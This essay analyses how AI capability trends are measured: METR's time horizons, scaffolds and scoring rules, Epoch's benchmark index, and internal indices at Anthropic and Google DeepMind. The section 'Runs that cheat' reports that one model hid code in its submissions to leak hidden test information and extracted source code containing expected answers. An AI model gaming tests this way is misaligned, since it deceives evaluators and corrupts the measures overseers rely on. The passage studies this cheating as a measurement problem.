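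A large difference in growth rates between clean and messy tasks should soon become visible. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on clean tasks and every seven months on messy ones, the ratio would double about every seven and a half months, and a 33-fold gap would grow to about 100-fold within a year. To measure this, a company could keep a random sample of the tasks its staff delegate now, including the failures, and give the same tasks to each new model.

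## Which models and dates enter the trend line

METR draws its trend line only through models with a longer measured horizon than every model released before them. A line through every model would include small, cheap ones, and would flatten if developers released more of them. A line through one developer's models depends less on differences between companies but has fewer points. Analysts can also leave out internal models or include only one model family, as dprkay (2026) did in *dprkay's Shortform* when redrawing a chart of Anthropic's models.

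Epoch AI prepared METR's horizons in four ways to see whether the choice matters. One series included only record-setters, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever their scores. The other two gave a value for every day, either by holding each record constant until the next one or by drawing a straight line between records. Holding records constant makes more frequent releases look like faster progress. If the gap between records shrinks from six months to one, the average age of the current record falls from three months to two weeks, which adds two and a half months of growth to the series even if models are improving no faster. Epoch AI's broad conclusions were the same with all four series.

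The trend line also depends on how models are dated. METR had completed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, 2026, but Anthropic did not publish them until November 9. Dating the model by when it existed would move it at least 47 days earlier, or 0.4 doublings at 3.6 months per doubling. A delay that grows over time also flattens the slope. If companies held models back for one month at the start of a two-year period and four months at the end, an internal doubling time of four months would appear to the public as 4.5 months.

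### Why records tend to be overestimates

Every measured horizon contains some error, and a model is more likely to set a record when the error makes its horizon too high. Suppose several models have the same true horizon, and METR's measurements of them are independent, with 95% of results between half and twice the true value. The table shows how far, on average, the highest result exceeds the true horizon.

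| Equally good models | Overestimate of the record | Equivalent progress at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 22% | 38 days |
| 4 | 44% | 69 days |
| 8 | 65% | 95 days |

If the number of closely matched models grows from two to eight over two years, the overestimate grows by 0.4 doublings, which makes a true doubling time of 4.3 months appear to be 4.0 months. Wider measurement errors at the top of a saturated suite have a similar effect. These figures are upper limits on the effect, because models share much of their error, and shared error doesn't give any model an advantage over the others.

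A record score that is high by chance also keeps later models off the trend line. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter, gives February 2026 horizons of 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 390 minutes for its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex. The newer model missed the record by 1%, a difference far smaller than METR can measure reliably. Choosing models by name before seeing their scores, as in Epoch AI's second series, avoids this problem.

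### Which models METR measures

METR can plot a record-setting model only if it has measured that model. METR says on its measurements page that it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI. It also measures some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. Its policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind".

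That condition makes gaps more likely among the strongest models, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on TH1.1. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured without giving a reason. Leaving out the missing models only makes the slope less certain if they were on the trend line, but makes the published trend too slow if they were above it.

METR sometimes measures a version that differs from the released model. It labels its entry for Claude Mythos Preview "early", and it also tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. Plotting an early snapshot at the final model's announcement date pairs an older system with a later date, which slightly understates progress.

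### Scaffolds, token budgets and repeated runs

A time horizon describes a model together with its scaffold. METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate those actions. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

METR's critics suspected that its scaffolds held the models back, because developers have put much more work into their own coding products. METR (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and Codex gave a longer one than METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

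METR noticed some reasons why the products might not help. They are designed to work with a human user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR also acknowledged that its adapted versions of both products were rough. The test is good evidence that scaffolding was not holding these two models back much, but it doesn't show how much a modern scaffold would help a model from 2023.

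Choosing the better-scoring scaffold for each model could also overestimate the model's horizon, because a scaffold can score higher by luck. METR largely avoids this by choosing the scaffold on a small development set and measuring the horizon on separate tasks.

Token budgets can also affect the measured horizon, and a budget that is large enough for one model and task suite can be too small for another. METR gave Opus 4.5 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 16 million. When it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million, the preliminary horizon estimate barely changed. In Lyptus Research's cybersecurity study, by contrast, a higher limit more than tripled the horizon.

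The number of runs per task matters much less. Suppose a model always passes a third of the tasks near its horizon, always fails another third and passes half its runs on the rest, which is close to METR's description of GPT-5. Running each task six times instead of once reduces the standard error of the model's average success rate by 15%. Going from six runs to eight reduces it by only another 1%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite.

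### Runs that cheat

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

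| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Changing the shape of the success curve moved recent models' horizons by at most a factor of two.

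Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed. This is the right measure for a user, but it understates capability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for a different skill. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR adds that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so even the standard figure partly reflects METR's instructions.

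METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for a risk assessment, but a result that METR interprets using the trend is not independent evidence for the trend.

Whether a model sets a record can also depend on how cheating is scored. According to gentic.news, a secondary source, GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and about 13 hours if successful cheating counted. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 would join the trend line only under the second rule. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon doubled once if cheating counts as failure and more than four times if it counts as success. If newer models cheat more, the scoring rule affects the trend line's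 slope as well as its level.

### How the starting year changes the doubling time

*AGI Progress Journal* compared trends with different starting points soon after METR added Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The first two doubling times in the table are METR's, and the other two are the newsletter's estimates. The last column starts from Opus 4.6's corrected horizon of 12 hours and extrapolates seven months, to early September 2026.

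| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 183 days | 27 hours |
| Since 2023 | 123 days | 40 hours |
| Since 2024, record-setters only | 100 days | 53 hours |
| Last six months | 45.5 days | 308 hours |

The doubling times date from before METR corrected its curve fitting in March, so they are probably a little too short. Even so, the choice of starting year changes the seven-month forecast by a factor of two, and using only the last six months changes it by a factor of 11.

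Faisal's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September, provides a rough check on the forecasts. The trend from the shortest window greatly overestimated the result, and the trend from the longest somewhat underestimated it. The reported figure is too imprecise to show whether starting in 2023 or 2024 gives the better forecast. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had an 80th percentile of around 40 hours, a level GPT-6 Astra roughly reached months before the end of the year.

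Short windows are unreliable because a few noisy measurements determine the slope. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and described the model as on-trend. GPT-5 had reached 137 minutes in August. From there, a seven-month doubling time would have put the November model at about 190 minutes, and a four-month doubling time at about 250. The range includes both values, as well as the 137 minutes that would mean no growth.

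Analysts can disagree about the doubling time for the same year. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Kwa and colleagues had found 143 days for models from 2024 onwards, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 but shorter than the one for 2024.

The starting year also helps explain why METR's headline doubling time fell between March 2025 and January 2026, since the first estimate went back to 2019 and the second only to 2023. The measured rate rose from 1.8 to 2.8 doublings per year, while the original suite gives 2.2 for the period since 2023. A little over half of the increase therefore came from the new suite and testing software, and the rest came from the later starting year and the models released in the meantime.

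### Whether the 2024 break is real

Kwa and colleagues reported the faster growth since 2024 after seeing the data. An analyst who can try several starting years will often find one that makes progress look faster. Suppose the true doubling time is seven months, and measured horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. A line fitted to seven models spread evenly over a year would then give a doubling time between 4.2 and 20 months 95% of the time. Kwa and colleagues' estimate for growth since 2024, 143 days or 4.7 months, also came from seven models, so chance alone could have produced it.

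Later models provide a fairer test. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 a year later, the longest horizon doubled 3.6 times, whereas a seven-month doubling time would predict 1.7 doublings. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling time of about five months. The two horizons come from different suites, but growth outpaced the old trend by enough to make a return to it unlikely.

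Part of the speed-up in 2024 may still come from the scale. Record horizons rose from four minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) to 39 minutes (o1, December 2024), passing through the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found. The growth from one hour to 12 hours lies beyond that region, so the region does not explain it.

Epoch AI checked whether the trend differed by type of model, rather than before and after a certain date. It fitted eight possible trends to the earlier data and tested how well each predicted later results. The main test, chosen in advance, was predicting six months ahead. For METR's time horizons and two other metrics, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

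This gives the break a plausible cause, and Epoch AI did not have to search for a starting date. But Epoch AI knew the results when it chose the categories, and several changes happened at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual metrics. The evidence for faster growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact date, cause or new rate.

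### Four trend shapes and their forecasts

A straight line on METR's logarithmic plot assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Moss's Bayesian reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fits four curves for ability over time. In that model, a linear rise in ability gives exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic curve adds a term in the square of time, so doubling times shrink. A power law can bend either way, but when fitted to METR's data it bends towards faster growth. A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

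All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well. They gave the following dates for a 50% horizon of one month.

| Growth in ability | Average forecast | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating | almost never | none |

These dates seem to be based on a month of about 720 hours, which includes nights and weekends. Kwa and colleagues use 167 working hours, which a model would reach 2.1 doublings earlier. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, using their definition would move the exponential forecast from September 2028 to about December 2027. That nine-month shift is almost as large as the ten-month difference between the linear and quadratic trends.

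The shape of the trend matters far more for longer targets. Moss's average forecast for a 125-year horizon is July 2032 with the linear trend and December 2029 with the quadratic one. To see why, suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 15 months and 125 years of full-time work after 57 months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches those targets after 13 and 31 months.

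The two scenarios would be hard to tell apart at first. After one year, the horizon in the accelerating scenario would be only 1.3 times as long as in the other, a difference within the error of a single measurement. After two years, it would be 6.5 times as long.

### Exponential or faster

METR argues for an exponential trend partly because it more closely fits models up to March 2025. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

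METR's comparison of fits also ends before most of the recent fast growth. METR's Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that the horizons go back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential, or a power law slightly faster than an exponential, would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models and again found little difference in fit between the four shapes. However, the combined data had a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well, and Moss thought it was probably better to forecast from the newer data alone. A constant doubling time since 2019 is therefore hard to defend, but the data are compatible with two successive exponential periods, the second faster than the first.

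The main argument for continued acceleration is that AI now speeds up AI research. Better models would shorten the time needed to build the next ones, and doubling times would keep shrinking. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their case on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect AI systems in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers.

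This argument uses evidence about the cause of growth, which METR's trend line can't provide. If the feedback began only recently, the horizons of earlier models would show little of it. But METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and a company that has sped up once will not necessarily keep accelerating. The forecast depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and on whether shortages of computing power or other bottlenecks slow progress.

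The horizons measured so far are consistent with either a large acceleration during 2026 or none, given the interval that Kinniment and colleagues report for the doubling time. An earlier argument for a sudden speed-up proved premature. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling reasons to expect that larger training runs and more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, possibly including an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes that month, and the first measured horizon above eight hours came six months later, with Opus 4.6.

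## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks saturate, so Epoch AI combines dozens of them, of varying difficulty, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The index doesn't use human completion times, so it avoids the problems with human baselines. But the size of a point on its scale depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and the formula it uses to combine them.

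### The formula and its scale

The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ is the one in METR's success curve. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the predicted score is 73% when C is one unit above D and 88% when C is two units above. With a slope of 2, it is 88% when C is one unit above D.

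As in item response theory, Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty, slope and capability together by finding the values that bring predicted scores closest to actual scores. They use each benchmark's average score because results on individual questions are often unavailable.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding five to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore assign a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. This puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at 150. Zero is arbitrary on both scales, so neither can show that one model is twice as capable as another.

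### How the index joins models with different test records

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Many pairs of old and new models have no benchmark in common, so the index has to compare them through other models that share benchmarks with both.

Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts its capability at 1. A new model scores 73% on a hard benchmark, the only one it was tested on. A third model links the two benchmarks. It scores 88% on the easy one, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. The new model's capability is then 3 if the hard benchmark has a slope of 1, but 2.5 if the slope is 2. Estimating that slope requires at least one more model with scores on both benchmarks. To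 get enough overlap, Ho and colleagues leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

### How one benchmark can change the gap between two models

Suppose two invented models, E and F, are tested on benchmarks that all have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Model E scores 50% on every benchmark. Model F scores 50% on mathematics and science but 88% on coding. Because the benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, a model's best-fitting capability is the one that predicts its average score. The last column converts the capability gap between the two models into time at 0.55 units a year, the growth rate Ho and colleagues found for the best models.

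| Benchmarks included | Model F's average | Gap between F and E | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science | 50% | 0 | none |
| Mathematics, science, coding | 63% | 0.52 units | 11 months |
| Mathematics, science, two coding benchmarks | 69% | 0.80 units | 17 months |

Epoch AI could get from the second row to the third without new data by splitting the coding benchmark into two similar halves. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in effect doubles its weight, and they suggest addressing this by using results on individual questions.

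Real models have uneven skills too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding a coding benchmark would therefore tend to raise Claude models relative to Google's Gemini models, and adding an image benchmark would tend to lower them. A model in the data set has about seven scores on average, so one benchmark can noticeably change its position.

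### Epoch's robustness checks

These effects largely average out in the long-run trend. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, randomly dropping some of the benchmarks each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark used to fix the scale, or the number of results a model needed to be included, also made little difference.

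Like METR's bootstrap, randomly dropping benchmarks can't show how kinds of work missing from the collection would affect the results. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

They also checked whether developers were training for particular tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers had publicly reported than on other benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences of similar size, so this is not good evidence that developers trained for the tests. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

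Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* presents a version that has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. This helps readers judge whether a small difference in scores is real, but the choice of benchmarks still matters.

### Faster growth from 2024

When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend line to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, almost twice as fast.

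They also found that capability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), through the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The table uses this formula to convert each growth rate into a doubling time.

| Models included | Units per year | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All, including those before 2023 | 0.42 | 5.4 months |
| Since 2023 | 0.55 | 4.1 months |
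| 2023 to April 2024 | 0.352 | 6.4 months |
| After April 2024 | 0.689 | 3.3 months |

As with METR's trend, the starting date has a large effect on the estimated speed-up. The slow period before the bend covers only about 15 months of releases. When Ho and colleagues added older models, for which they had much less data, the speed-up fell from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times.

Their method for finding such bends also gives many false alarms. In simulations, it usually detected a real doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of the simulations that didn't contain one. In the real data, the growth rate rose 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration. The index alone is therefore weak evidence for a break in 2024, and much of the case depends on growth in METR's time horizons having sped up in the same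 year.

An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 estimated recent growth at about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new one. The rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 174 is equivalent to 19 points a year. That rate is based on only two models, but Bogaart and colleagues also note that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models that preceded GPT-6 Astra.

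### Lewis's case against the scale

Gregory Lewis's objection that no scale of AI capability has equal units also applies to the index. Lewis thinks the formula assumes equal units and the data can't confirm this assumption.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise in score from 95% to 98% on the logistic curve represents a capability gain of 0.95 units, about the same as a rise from 50% to 72%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the first gain would be about a seventh of the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve. The data therefore don't show which curve gives the right sizes for capability gains.

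Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall trend and worries more about how benchmarks change over time. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If the new ones have steeper slopes, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. The index should correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope, but it assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. If the fitted slopes of the new benchmarks are too low, the index overestimates growth:

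measured growth = true growth × (true slope / fitted slope)

Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The fitting method includes a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero, and without it the ratio is about two. If two is correct and the fit compensates for the whole difference by exaggerating differences in the models' capabilities, it overstates growth on the new benchmarks by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. That could explain only part of the 1.95-fold speed-up.

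The benchmarks' subject matter also changed. Many of the new benchmarks in 2024 tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers introduced models trained to reason. A general index that gives these skills more weight will show faster progress for the models that are best at them.

Lewis argues that a similar artefact could affect METR's time horizons. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require many. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake causes failure, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole task from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement would therefore appear to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. If both measures are distorted in this way, their agreement about 2024 is not independent evidence of faster progress.

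### What the order of the models can show

The best reply to Lewis is that some comparisons of speed don't require equal units. If two developers' models pass through the same range of scores, an analyst can compare how many months each developer took. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the answer as long as the models stay in the same order.

On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, OpenAI's models went from 1.77 (GPT-4o, May 2024) to 2.28 (o1, December 2024) in seven months. Anthropic's took 11 months to go from 1.81 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) to 2.26 (Claude Opus 4, May 2025). Because Anthropic's range lies within OpenAI's, OpenAI was faster over that range on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

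The comparison also suggests that a stretched scale does not fully explain the apparent speed-up in 2024. Stretching would have made both companies appear to speed up as they passed through that range, but Anthropic's best models gained 0.41 units in the 11 months before June 2024 and 0.45 in the 11 months after. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts begun in 2024, similarly finds that the break that year came from OpenAI's models and does not appear in Anthropic's.

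This reply does not answer Lewis's point about subject matter. If the new benchmarks favoured reasoning models, they would have favoured OpenAI, which released such models first, and a different mix of benchmarks could have changed the order itself. The proposed artefact in METR's data is less convincing, because the move to longer tasks began about a year too early to explain a break in 2024. GPT-4 already had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, well beyond the 30-second limit of the single-step tasks.

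### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, which includes unreleased models. AECI is the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In dprkay's redrawn version of METR's chart, the recent trend is 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

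METR got speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times from other reasonable analyses, a wider range than the confidence interval. Including models from all developers, not just Anthropic, lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own trend the better guide.

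nostalgebraist suggests another explanation. OpenAI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, its recent growth is partly catching up, and there is less reason to expect another doubling. The change in late 2025 is also visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, so it does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks or on its unreleased models.

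### One jump or a faster rate

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models above its Opus family. Anthropic calculated that the model scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above that trend. Anthropic's progress may have been one large jump, with no lasting change in the growth rate.

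A single jump can look like faster growth. If scores jump by 5.8 points in the middle of a one-year period and all later models share the gain, the slope of a line fitted to that year increases by 1.5 × 5.8, or 8.7 points a year. Growth of 15 points a year would then appear to be almost 24, or 1.6 times as fast, even if the rate was the same before and after the jump.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways to see how well the data support each explanation. One version shows only public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support a jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks that the unreleased models rule this out, and reports that adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

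Leaving out the Mythos models has the opposite effect. dprkay fitted a line to the Opus models, plus two older Sonnet models that had no Opus counterpart, and found recent growth of 34.8 points a year, about 2.3 times the earlier rate on METR's chart. The Opus models can't keep growing that fast for long while the Mythos trend is 27 to 29 points a year, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay suggests that Opus models are catching up partly because Anthropic can now use Mythos models to help train them.

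| Analysis | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a steeper trend | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, the same but with the steeper trend starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |
| dprkay, without Mythos models | about 2.3 times |

According to dprkay, METR rejected the idea that there was only a jump and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that the statement about compute may refer only to the change in slope, in which case training a larger model could still have caused a one-time jump. A jump combined with a moderate acceleration fits the data quite well, and dprkay suspects that growth was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached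 twice the old rate only recently.

The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. An estimate of 1.9 is just below the required doubling, while 1.4 is well below it.

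Cotra also uses the speed-up to estimate how much faster AI makes Anthropic's researchers, and small differences in the ratio lead to large differences in this estimate. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than the total. Cotra's simple model then squares the algorithmic speed-up to get the increase in research labour, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. The table applies this reasoning to METR's estimates, assuming that algorithms originally contributed 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate.

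| Measured speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.5 times | 20 times |

The table attributes the whole speed-up to research labour, and Cotra adds that the increase must be even larger if new ideas are getting harder to find. But choices about which models to include and which line to fit can change the estimate from a modest boost to a 20-fold one. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

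### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index. According to the news site Decrypt, the company reported in October 2026 that its index had risen steadily and that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

The two companies' results can both be correct, since AI could be speeding up research more at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind. The companies may also treat unusually strong models differently. The trend stays straight if an analyst treats a high score as an exception with a known cause. The same score looks like the start of an acceleration if later models are equally far above the old line.

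Lewis's objection is strongest when the comparison involves two separate indices. The same progress could appear as a steady rise on one index and a doubled rate on the other if the companies chose benchmarks with different slopes or subjects. Epoch AI could compare the companies more reliably by scoring both sets of models, including the unreleased ones, on the same benchmarks and measuring how many months each company took to cover the same range of scores.

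## Can the designer of a metric credibly report its trend?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both report progress on indices they designed themselves. METR and Epoch AI don't sell AI models, but they also publish trends in measures they designed. A sceptic might reject all of these trends, arguing that a group with so much control over a measure can get whatever growth rate it likes.

That objection mixes up four faults. A figure is incorrect if it is far from the true value. A method is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction. A group has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain or lose from the result it reports. A figure lacks credibility if outsiders have no good reason to believe it, whether or not it is correct.

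A conflict of interest, a biased method and a wrong result can each occur without the others. Until March 2026, a penalty in METR's curve-fitting code exaggerated recent models' horizons, but an ordinary oversight is enough to explain that mistake. A group with a strong conflict of interest can use an unbiased method, and a biased method can give the right answer by luck. In its policy for researchers, MIT (2025) assumes that the university can often reduce the risk of bias by managing a conflict, provided the researcher discloses it fully and promptly. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check a result, but not evidence that the result is wrong.

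### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's case has four premises:

1. The group that reports the trend also makes the choices behind it.
2. Those choices can change the headline figure materially.
3. The group has a stake in the figure.
4. Nothing outside the group constrains its choices.

If all four are true, the group has the ability and the incentive to publish a misleading trend, and nobody is in a position to notice. The trend could still be correct, but outsiders would have little reason to believe it on the group's word.

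### Who makes the choices

METR picks the tasks, hires the baseliners, sets the scoring rules and decides which models to measure, so its choices could affect the trend it reports. The best objection is that METR can't make a model pass a task, and once it has fixed a suite, differences between models depend mainly on what developers build. METR also aims to apply the same conventions throughout, and a group that keeps its rules has much less freedom with its tenth model than with its first. But METR has replaced or expanded its suite twice since March 2025, and each new suite involves new choices.

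AI companies also make some of the choices. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 and labels 12 of them partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family. In a partnership, the developer decides which versions of a model to share before release and what else to reveal about them. Other researchers designed many of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, so Epoch has less control in that respect, but it decides which benchmarks to include and how to combine them. The premise is therefore largely true of both METR and Epoch AI.

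### Different answers from the same data

Other sciences provide good evidence that analytical choices affect results. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. One team estimated that the odds of a red card were 11% lower for these players, and another that they were almost three times as high. The median estimate was that the odds were 31% higher. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

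The teams used different statistical models and adjusted for different factors, such as a player's position. Neither their prior beliefs nor their expertise explained much of the variation in their results, and even the analyses rated highly by other participants reached different results. So competent people can reach quite different answers without trying to favour any of them.

*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how this freedom can bias a result even if the analyst runs only one analysis. The analyst makes a sensible choice after looking at the data, but would have made another sensible choice if the data had looked different. Standard measures of uncertainty assume that the choice didn't depend on the data. For example, an analyst who sees METR's plot steepen in early 2024 might fit a separate line from that date. If the plot had steepened in mid-2023, the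 line would have started there. The analyst fits only one line and hides nothing, but choosing the start date this way tends to pick out periods in which chance made growth look fast.

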